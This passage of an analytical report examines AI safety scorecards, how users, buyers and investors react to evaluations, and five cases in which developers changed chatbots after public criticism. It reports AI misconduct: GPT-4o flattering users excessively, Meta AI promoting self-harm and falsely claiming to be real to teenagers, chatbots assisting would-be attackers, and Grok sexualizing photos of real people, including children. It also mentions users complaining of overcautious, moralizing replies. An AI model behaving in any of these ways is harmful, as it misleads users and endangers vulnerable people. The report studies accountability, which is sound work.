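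Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much on average as those written by companies, which can include information that isn't public yet. Companies that skip the report may also be more secretive in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

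The small declines at Amazon, Anthropic and Google are therefore very weak evidence of whether those companies became more secretive. OpenAI's loss of 14 points and Meta's of 29 are harder to dismiss, because both companies wrote their own reports, and IBM and Writer improved under the same new rules. The researchers also found specific information that companies had stopped disclosing. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. In 2024, but not in 2025, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power. Mistral's decline is partly due to a change of product, from a model that anyone could download to one that it kept closed.

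A new edition that kept the 2025 indicators could settle some of this, but the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presents the December 2025 paper as the current one. Even with such an edition, a rise in scores would be hard to credit to the index, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers aligned some indicators with the official template for that summary.

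### The crowded middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one, and they know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

The earlier scores give this idea some support. The five companies scored between 12 and 54 points in 2023, between 41 and 60 in 2024, and between 31 and 46 in 2025. Amazon scored lowest in 2023 and gained 29 points in the next edition, which is consistent with embarrassment at coming last. Meta scored highest in 2023 and has since lost its lead, which suggests that it did not value the lead much.

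But the companies could have ended up in the middle even if they didn't care about their rank. Large companies have the staff to write policies on acceptable use and privacy, which earn points for distribution and use. They also face copyright lawsuits over their training data and see their computing power as a competitive advantage, so they say little about either. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model. DeepSeek, which is not in the Forum, did about as well as Meta.

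Interviews with the people who decide what to disclose could help separate these explanations. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 study of the Ranking Digital Rights Index, which graded 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The researcher read internal documents from the index, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index clearly had influence.

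The middle scores don't fit the theory of unraveling, since the large developers evidently expect little punishment for silence. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged not publicly disclosing the information for 30, and Amazon did the same for 33.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may score higher because their customers penalize companies that disclose little. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them. The four companies that Wan and colleagues class as business sellers averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers.

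That comparison isn't quite fair, because all four business sellers wrote their own reports and only two of the seven mixed companies did. Among companies that wrote their own reports, the business sellers averaged 68 and Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36, so most of the gap remains. But Amazon, the fourth business seller, scored only 39, and one company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company focused on business customers. If other business sellers with little to disclose also declined, the average of 68 overstates how transparent business sellers are.

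### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgment. The first edition graded six companies in November 2024. The fourth edition, in July 2026, graded nine on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (companies' written plans for dangerous capabilities), existential safety, governance and information sharing. The Institute says in its summary it wants to make safety practices comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards."

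The Institute's staff collect evidence from public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, and can add written reasons. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts. The Institute averages their grades in each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Answered the 2026 survey |
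|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D− | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | C− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | C− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

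Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one got a better grade and four got worse ones. Some of these changes are very small. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, and the report's text still calls its grade a C+. If five experts graded OpenAI's governance, a grade one whole letter higher from one of them would have raised the domain score by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03, enough to restore the C+.

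Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and done more testing. xAI's fall has several possible causes. The reviewers criticized xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual abuse material involving children. The Institute had also just added two indicators to that domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, so part of the fall may reflect things that earlier editions didn't grade. xAI also stopped answering the survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators.

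The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five, although only 0.01 points separate fifth place from sixth. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers something to credit. Five companies also answered for the December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency. The index now covers one more company, but the number that answer has not risen.

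### The pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. The most important finding of the July 2026 edition is that all four have weakened or dropped it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has effectively voided the commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

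The reviewers disapproved of Anthropic's retreat, and one wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Anthropic still received the best grade of any company for its safety framework, a B−, because the rest of the framework was more detailed than its rivals'. A grade one full letter lower would still have left Anthropic ahead of OpenAI overall. Safety frameworks are one of six domains, so the drop would have lowered Anthropic's overall score by 0.17, and its lead was 0.38.

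All four companies weakened their pledges, so none of them fell below another in the ranking for doing so. Companies that weakened a pledge also got better grades than those that had never published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, got a D− in that domain, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed it.

This suggests that grades have little influence on expensive decisions. A developer that pauses could lose its market position, which matters far more to it than a fraction of a grade. The companies might have retreated further without the index, which nobody can observe, but the index did not keep them to their pledges. The Institute notes that several companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the index deserves little credit for those either.

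### Does disclosure make anyone safer?

Critics can reasonably object that scorecards reward paperwork. When companies replied to their draft scores, they gained almost ten points on the transparency index within weeks, mostly by explaining themselves better. IBM got 95 points, and almost all of its answers follow the format of the examples the researchers supplied. A company can also earn a point by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the company that does.

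The AI Safety Index has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't always tell whether a company lacks good safety practices or just doesn't disclose them. It deals with this partly by grading policies and conduct separately. Meta's policy on whistleblowers scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

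Meta's other grades also show how practice and outcomes can diverge. Meta finished fourth overall but got a D− for current harms, the domain closest to how products affect people. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished lower overall but each got a C− in that domain. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly recommends using the index to compare how suppliers govern themselves, not to rank their products.

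Still, readers may learn something about products from grades for practice. Six of the companies also appear in the Anti-Defamation League's test of chatbot answers about antisemitism. The two rankings of these six agree moderately well (rank correlation 0.66). Anthropic came first and OpenAI second in both, but DeepSeek came third in the antisemitism test and last of the six in the Institute's ranking. With only six companies, agreement at least this close would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

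Disclosure is most useful when it lets an outsider check something. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index had tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM had published a risk test with the code and prompts that others need to repeat it and check the figures. The same index gives one point for an organization chart, which won't help anyone find a dangerous answer. Companies would find it harder to score well with paperwork alone if an index gave extra points for repeatable safety tests.

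Documentation is even scarcer for AI agents. A February 2026 study of 30 agents found published formal safety documents for only four. A buyer can't tell whether the other 26 are unsafe or just undocumented, which is a good reason to grade disclosure even though disclosure isn't the same as safety.

### Whose judgment is it?

Every scorecard also needs a weight for each item. The transparency index gives the organization chart as much weight as the published risk test. Equal weighting is simple but hard to defend as a measure of importance. The AI Safety Index weights its domains equally, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain equally, each existential safety indicator counts two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator.

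The existential safety domain covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people, and no company got better than a D+. A reader who thinks this danger is remote could leave the domain out. That would raise Anthropic's overall score to about 2.9, a B−, but the top four companies would stay in the same order.

A harder problem is that the reviewers may share a point of view. Averaging seven grades reduces random errors, so if each reviewer were typically off by half a letter, the average would typically be off by only about a fifth of a letter. But if all seven were half a letter too harsh, the average would be too. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who directs a center for AI that is compatible with human interests; David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk; and Sneha Revanur, who runs an organization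 that campaigns for AI regulation.

The Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and several of them work mainly on technical subjects. People who study a danger for a living may understand it better than others, so a view they share isn't necessarily wrong. But the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. It could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone. It could also add a few reviewers who are skeptical of catastrophic risk. If they ranked the companies in nearly the same order, the charge of shared bias would be much weaker.

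The Institute also has its own policy views. Its president, Max Tegmark, partly blamed a lack of regulation for the conditions described in the December 2025 edition, according to The American Bazaar. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could have excellent safety practices and still oppose such a ban.

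This indicator probably makes little difference to the results. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, as is the one for answering the Institute's survey. If the reviewers weighed all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on both would raise a company's overall score by about 0.13. That would be enough to swap the ranks of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but not to move Google DeepMind above OpenAI. The Institute would therefore lose very little by dropping the two indicators, and a company with a bad grade would lose an easy excuse.

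The transparency index also has possible conflicts of interest. The Stanford center behind it has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM came first by 23 points. The researchers disclose the partnerships and say these did not affect the scores. They also publish the indicators and each company's report, so readers who suspect favoritism can check each of IBM's 95 points.

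## How users, buyers and investors respond

Grades and test results put pressure on a developer only if someone acts on them. Americans tell pollsters that they want independent safety tests, but people who want the tests may not switch chatbots because of the results.

### What people tell pollsters

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent of 1,690 US adults polled in June supported making AI companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and that the same share supported independent review before release. In an earlier Gallup survey, described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72 percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies.

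People can easily tell a pollster they favor testing and never read a result. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

Distrust hasn't kept people away from chatbots. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center, reported by The Next Web (2026), 49 percent of US adults used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Forty percent said AI would be worse for society, and 71 percent said it would make their personal data less secure. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) found that 84 percent of active users in the US and UK had at least two concerns about chatbots and still used them every week. F-Secure sells security products, and a survey of active users misses people who quit because they were worried. But Pew's figures suggest that far more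 people have started using chatbots since 2024 than have stopped.

### Labels, prices and warnings

Experiments can show whether a warning changes what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. The analysis included 2,610 participants in four groups. The first group saw no label, the second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, and the third saw a banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

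The plain AI label had no detectable effect. People who saw either flattery warning trusted the chatbot slightly less and were less inclined to use it again for similar questions, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.15, a random person who saw the warning would be less inclined to use the chatbot again than a random person who saw no label about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning had no effect.

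The warnings didn't reliably weaken the chatbot's influence. People remained about as sure that they were in the right, and about as willing to apologize or make amends. A small benefit is still possible. For both flattery warnings, the 95 percent interval for how right people felt includes reductions of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter.

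Participants were less interested in using the chatbot again, but this is only limited evidence about whether users would switch to another one. They had only one chatbot to use, and none of the banners compared it with a rival.

Paying for information is a stricter test than rating a chatbot. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports a shopping game in which 610 people could either take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins or share personal data with an AI and get a basket worth 35. The shared data might leak, which would raise a later price by 30 coins. Participants could bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round.

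The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone could avoid a leak by giving up the 15 coins that the AI added. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins for it on average, or about 35 cents, and the others bid 13.6. These bids show demand for assurance, but probably not for privacy in particular, because some participants played a version in which a lottery raised the price instead of a leak, and they bid about as much.

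The game was much simpler than choosing a chatbot. The label was perfectly reliable, and players risked losing a known sum themselves within minutes. Erlei and colleagues also found that people whose data had leaked were more likely than others to use the AI in the second round. That comparison is skewed because only people who had chosen the AI in the first round could have their data leaked.

The game also suggests that publishing a figure for the risk of a leak could reassure users. When players knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the AI, the same as in the lottery version. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, 34 percent shared their age, gender and income with the AI, compared with 56 percent in the lottery version.

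*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings in everyday use. Forty-five frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude installed a browser extension that used a second AI model to check each reply. In the first week, the extension recorded problems without alerting users. In the second, it showed them a notice when it detected a problem such as flattery or a possibly invented fact.

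Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. Their behavior changed much less. They questioned, corrected or asked for a source for 8.7 percent of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8 percent in the second, a rise that was not statistically significant. They also reported comparing answers from different AI models less often than before, though that drop wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study had no control group, but it gives no sign that warnings led people to compare models more. Some users took the message "No issues detected" as assurance that a reply was accurate, and a good published score could mislead people in the same way.

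### What users would pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Each chose several times between two hypothetical chatbot plans that differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. Users valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. Zou, who works for the company Profound, didn't include safety results. Adding an independent safety grade to the plans would show what users would pay for a safer chatbot, at least in hypothetical choices.

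Answers to Zou's questions about trust suggest that existing test results reach few people. Claude came first in the published tests of antisemitism and violence, and in most of NewsGuard's audits. Yet only 41 percent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted chatbots. The equivalent figure was 54 percent for ChatGPT and 60 percent for Gemini. Among Claude's users, 76 percent ranked it in their top three, although some presumably chose it because they already trusted it.

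### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Users can punish a developer quickly. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports estimates by Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Claude's US downloads roughly doubled over two days, rising by 37 percent on the first and 51 percent on the second. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

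These figures cover changes over a day or two, and the reports don't give the starting levels. If one user in 1,000 uninstalls ChatGPT on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so on that Saturday. ChatGPT's downloads fell by 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but they had risen by 14 percent on Friday, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*, so Sunday's downloads were only about 6 percent below Thursday's.

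Surveys taken before and after the campaign give a rough idea of whether its effect lasted. In mid-February, 44 percent of US adults used ChatGPT and 6 percent used Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). That is about 90 and 12 percent of chatbot users. In Zou's June survey, 86 percent of users had used ChatGPT in the past month and 34 percent had used Claude. Claude probably gained users, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Zou recruited from an online panel whose members may try more AI products than most people. ChatGPT was still the main chatbot for 58 percent of Zou's users, and it came first in YouGov's (2026) brand rankings.

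The reported reasons for quitting had little to do with dangerous answers. Some people objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are safety issues of a kind but concern how a government might use the model. Others objected to OpenAI's politics or to government enforcement operations that used its tools. According to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, many heavy users left because the product had become worse, complaining of long, overcautious, moralizing replies. A developer could respond to that complaint by weakening its safeguards.

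*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes another campaign, the Keep4o movement, whose supporters wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available and let users refuse a switch to another model. They were organized and persistent, but the model they wanted to keep had behaved much worse than GPT-5 in the app tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

The campaign against ChatGPT shows that many people will act on a simple story about a company's conduct when there is an obvious alternative. Researchers could find out whether people also act on test results by using the same app data to check whether Perplexity and Meta AI lost users after CCDH reported in March that both had helped would-be attackers in nearly every reply.

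### Why user pressure is weak

Most users of the leading chatbots don't pay, so they have no subscription to cancel. In Zou's survey, 32 percent of ChatGPT users and 18 percent of Gemini users had a paid plan. Free users still matter to a company that wants to sell advertising or future subscriptions, but losing one costs it less than losing a subscriber.

Habit also protects developers from losing users. A chatbot that has stored a user's files, preferences and old conversations is more convenient than a new one, and convenience seems to matter a lot to users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), ChatGPT's users rated its design as their strongest reason for choosing it, followed by its speed and how well it suited their work. Users can still switch, however. Zou found that 43 percent of users already chose different chatbots for different tasks.

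Some chatbot faults please the user but hurt someone else. A man who asks a flattering chatbot about a quarrel with his sister hears that he was right and sees no need to apologize. He may come back for more advice, but his sister, the person harmed, isn't a customer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which users preferred flattering AI to systems that challenged them, so a developer that made its chatbot less flattering might lose users.

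Even a selfish user who understood the risks perfectly might not bother to switch chatbots, because a difference in safety that is large for the public can be too small for any one user to notice. Suppose one chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations and a rival does so half as often. Someone who has 500 conversations a year would avoid one dangerous answer every 40 years by switching. If a million such people switched, together they would avoid 25,000 a year.

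Published grades are also too coarse for many choices. A parent can't use the AI Safety Index's company grades to find out whose chatbot gives better advice about fever medicine. Users choose by task to some extent. Claude was the main chatbot for 7 percent of Zou's users overall but for 33 percent of coding tasks. A score for dangerous medical advice, shown where people look for medical advice, would suit that behavior better than an overall grade.

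### Employers, governments and insurers

Some users can't choose their chatbot because their employer or school chooses it for them. Among Copilot's users in Zou's survey, 20 percent had a plan through work or school and 8 percent paid for their own. Developers that sell mainly to businesses disclose more, but a tender that required a particular test result, or a contract lost because of one, would be much more direct evidence that such buyers respond to evaluations.

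A large buyer can also push a developer toward fewer restrictions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military access to Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. The label would have ended Anthropic's federal contracts and barred government contractors from working with the company. Anthropic refused, and Claude then rose to the top of Apple's app rankings. The dispute shows how much pressure a buyer can apply, but no published evaluation prompted it.

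Moreira Tomei and colleagues based their case for insurers on an analogy with commercial property. To confirm their case, a researcher would have to show that businesses pay more for insurance, or can't get it, when they use a chatbot that failed a published test. Even then, the cost or loss of insurance would affect the developer only if those businesses changed suppliers or demanded a fix.

### Share prices

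Stock markets react to news within minutes, so investors could in principle punish a developer on the day a bad evaluation appears. Shen (2026) looked for a broader effect in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorting 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and testing whether stocks sensitive to each type of news earned different returns. Only news in the misinformation category was reliably linked to returns. After standard adjustments, the stocks that responded most positively to it earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that responded least positively.

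The largest peaks in the misinformation measure came mainly from news about AI law and policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so this result has less to do with false answers than it seems to. Shen suggests that investors earned a reward for holding stocks exposed to policy uncertainty. The articles didn't produce a usable measure for unsafe or unreliable AI systems, the category closest to a failed chatbot test.

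Investors respond to news about what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared the returns of companies whose shares move closely with AI's progress with those of companies whose shares don't, and found that the gap was larger around major model releases. It did not test whether a developer loses value after a bad safety evaluation.

Such a test would be difficult. If a company's shares typically move by 1.5 percent a day for unrelated reasons, a single report would have to move them by about 3 percent to stand out from chance. Google's parent company makes most of its money from advertising, so even a very poor score for Gemini might not move its shares that much. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in the years Shen studied, so a researcher would have to look at their funding rounds, which are too infrequent to link to any one report.

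## Cases in which developers changed course after public exposure

Developers have sometimes changed a product within days of public criticism, even though users rarely switch chatbots over a test result. Reporters and the companies documented five cases from 2025 and early 2026 well enough to show when critics exposed a problem, when the company faced other pressure and when it made changes. None of the five started with an outside group testing a chatbot and publishing the results.

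### ChatGPT's flattery

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it flattered them excessively, and posted screenshots (CNN, 2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the chatbot's hidden instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

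*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that before the update's release, users who tried it liked it and were more likely to come back daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off and discussed its flattery in an internal channel. OpenAI released the update anyway. Its release process had no test for flattery, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

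Much the same criticism that had failed inside the company succeeded in public a few days later. This is the most direct comparison of private and public warnings among these cases, though the public complaints also gave OpenAI far more evidence than a few colleagues' impressions. OpenAI was also watching its own usage data that weekend, so the screenshots may not have been the only reason it changed course. It did thank "everyone who's spoken up" in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and it promised to add tests for flattery and to let such faults block a release.

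OpenAI only partly fixed the problem. It restored a version from late March, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying." An earlier version would have lacked gains in math, science and coding. A CNN reporter asked the restored chatbot whether she was a god and got a sensible answer, but one question is very weak evidence that the chatbot had become less sycophantic.

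Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested both models with psychiatrists at Stanford. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found a significant improvement, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The outcry in April contributed to these improvements by helping to alert OpenAI to the danger for fragile users, as did an earlier study with the MIT laboratory and reports of users' troubling conversations.

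Public pressure also worked against a move to a safer model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it only in February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

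### Google's late model card

Google's lapse was easier to check because it had publicly promised to publish a document and hadn't. In July 2023, at the White House, it pledged to report its safety tests for every major model that went beyond the state of the art. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, without a model card (its name for a system card). Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the launch announcement didn't contain the word "safety."

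Google told *Fortune* on April 2 that the safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro were "forthcoming," but a week later it still hadn't published them, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. Kevin Bankston, who works on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager" and noted that it left out key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

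On April 28 Google added a mention of outside testers, without naming them. A longer report followed in late June. The April date comes from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group that was organizing a protest against the company.

On August 29, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) lists their demands: that Google treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set schedule, and name its outside testers and say when they did their testing. The first demand mattered because Google had called the March release a "preview" while offering the model widely to American college students. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that testers including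 the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose model card must have been out by launch day. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the release date as November 18, 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the card's latest update. Google also published a separate report on severe risks that month.

Public criticism explains only part of what Google did. Google had promised a card before the Fortune story appeared, so the story may have sped up the card's release but probably didn't cause it. The mention of outside testers is better evidence that criticism had an effect, because Fortune had asked about outside testing and Google's first version of the card had left it out. The lawmakers' demands may explain the card's prompt release in November, but new European disclosure rules may have mattered as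 much.

### Meta's rules for teenagers

*Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a leaked internal Meta document whose contents Reuters published on August 14, 2025. Meta's rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to give false medical information. Outside testing could not have revealed that Meta had approved this behavior in writing, whereas outsiders could see that Google's document was missing.

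On August 28, Common Sense Media (2025) published its own assessment of Meta AI, which was open to users as young as 13. It reported that the chatbot readily promoted self-harm, eating disorders and drug use and misled teenagers by claiming to be real, and it recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Meta also faced political pressure, since Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into its chatbot rules soon after the Reuters story.

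According to Reuters (2025), Meta announced on August 29 that it would train its systems not to flirt with minors or discuss self-harm or suicide with them. It would also temporarily restrict teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity, which ruled out ones such as "Step Mom." The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that a spokesperson admitted the earlier rules had been inadequate and called the new ones "interim changes."

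Flirting was the subject of the Reuters story and self-harm was prominent in the Common Sense Media test, so Meta's list matches what critics had just published. The Reuters story is the more likely cause because it had been out for two weeks, whereas Meta had only a day to react to the test unless it had seen the results beforehand.

A few months later, CCDH tested a related problem, responses to requests about violence, and Meta AI helped the supposed teenagers in nearly every reply. This suggests that Meta fixed what the press had exposed and did much less about similar dangers to the same users. It doesn't show that Meta broke its promise, because violence wasn't on the company's list of changes.

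### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, many created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after forming sexual relationships with its chatbots, and his family sued the company in October 2024. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that, on the day the family sued, Character.AI introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors.

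More families sued over the next year, and Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) describes growing pressure from lawmakers. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that by November 25 it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day and then lower the limit. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that teenagers would get other features, such as making videos and stories with characters, and that the company would check users' ages with its own software and outside tools.

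The company said it had listened to regulators, safety experts and parents. A year of lawsuits over children's deaths and injuries is a more obvious cause of the ban than any product testing some of those experts may have done. Press coverage made the lawsuits more damaging, and KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* attributes the ban to political pressure and news reports. It is hard to say how much the coverage added.

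The effectiveness of Character.AI's ban depends on its age checks, which people doubted from the start, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tells parents that the restriction has applied since November 25. This confirms the policy, but checking whether a 15-year-old can get in by claiming to be 18 would be a better test of it. CCDH's testers, posing as 13-year-olds, got replies from Character.AI around that time, though some of their tests may have preceded the ban.

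A ban on all minors could also do some harm at first. According to KQED, a bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that teenagers who lost their chatbots might hurt themselves. The company apparently saw the same danger, since it phased the ban in slowly.

### Grok's images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them look sexually suggestive or naked. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Researchers contributed some figures, including an analysis of more than 20,000 Grok-generated images mentioned by DW, but the images themselves caused most of the outrage. When reporters asked the company about the problem, it at first replied only "legacy media lies," according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

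In the second week of January, the company limited image editing to paying subscribers. TechSpot reports that this blocked free users only when they made requests in public replies to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its app. Meanwhile, some governments issued warnings or banned Grok, and California announced an investigation on January 14.

That same day, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, for any user, including paying ones. X said it would also stop users from generating new images of this kind in places where they are illegal, including the UK.

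X blocked new images only where they were illegal, so it evidently based the scope of that rule on legal risk. But it banned the editing of photographs everywhere, including places where this might have been legal, and public disgust better explains that ban.

People checked these changes faster than in any other case. Musk invited users to try to break the new restrictions, and by January 15 multiple reports suggested that Grok was still undressing people, according to The Washington Times (2026). Such checks don't require a laboratory, and those that exposed the gaps in the subscriber limit probably helped bring about the broader ban a week later.

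### Incidents, evaluations and legal risk

The table compares the five cases. The entries for cost and legal risk are rough judgments.

| Case | What started the pressure | What critics wanted | Cost to the company | Legal risk at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Users' screenshots | Withdrawal of one update | Low | Low |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A missing document | A full safety report, then testers' names | Low | Low |
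| Meta AI | Leaked rules | No romantic chats with children | Moderate | Growing |
| Character.AI | A death and a lawsuit | Protection of minors, by various means | High | High |
| Grok | Sexualized images of real people | An end to such images | Moderate | High |

Google's case is the closest to an independent evaluation, because its critics compared what it had published with what it had promised, much as a scorecard does. In the other cases, an incident or a leak came first, and formal tests came later or played a supporting role. Unlike a failure rate of 30 percent, a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible business idea needs no explanation, and incidents also have victims who can sue.

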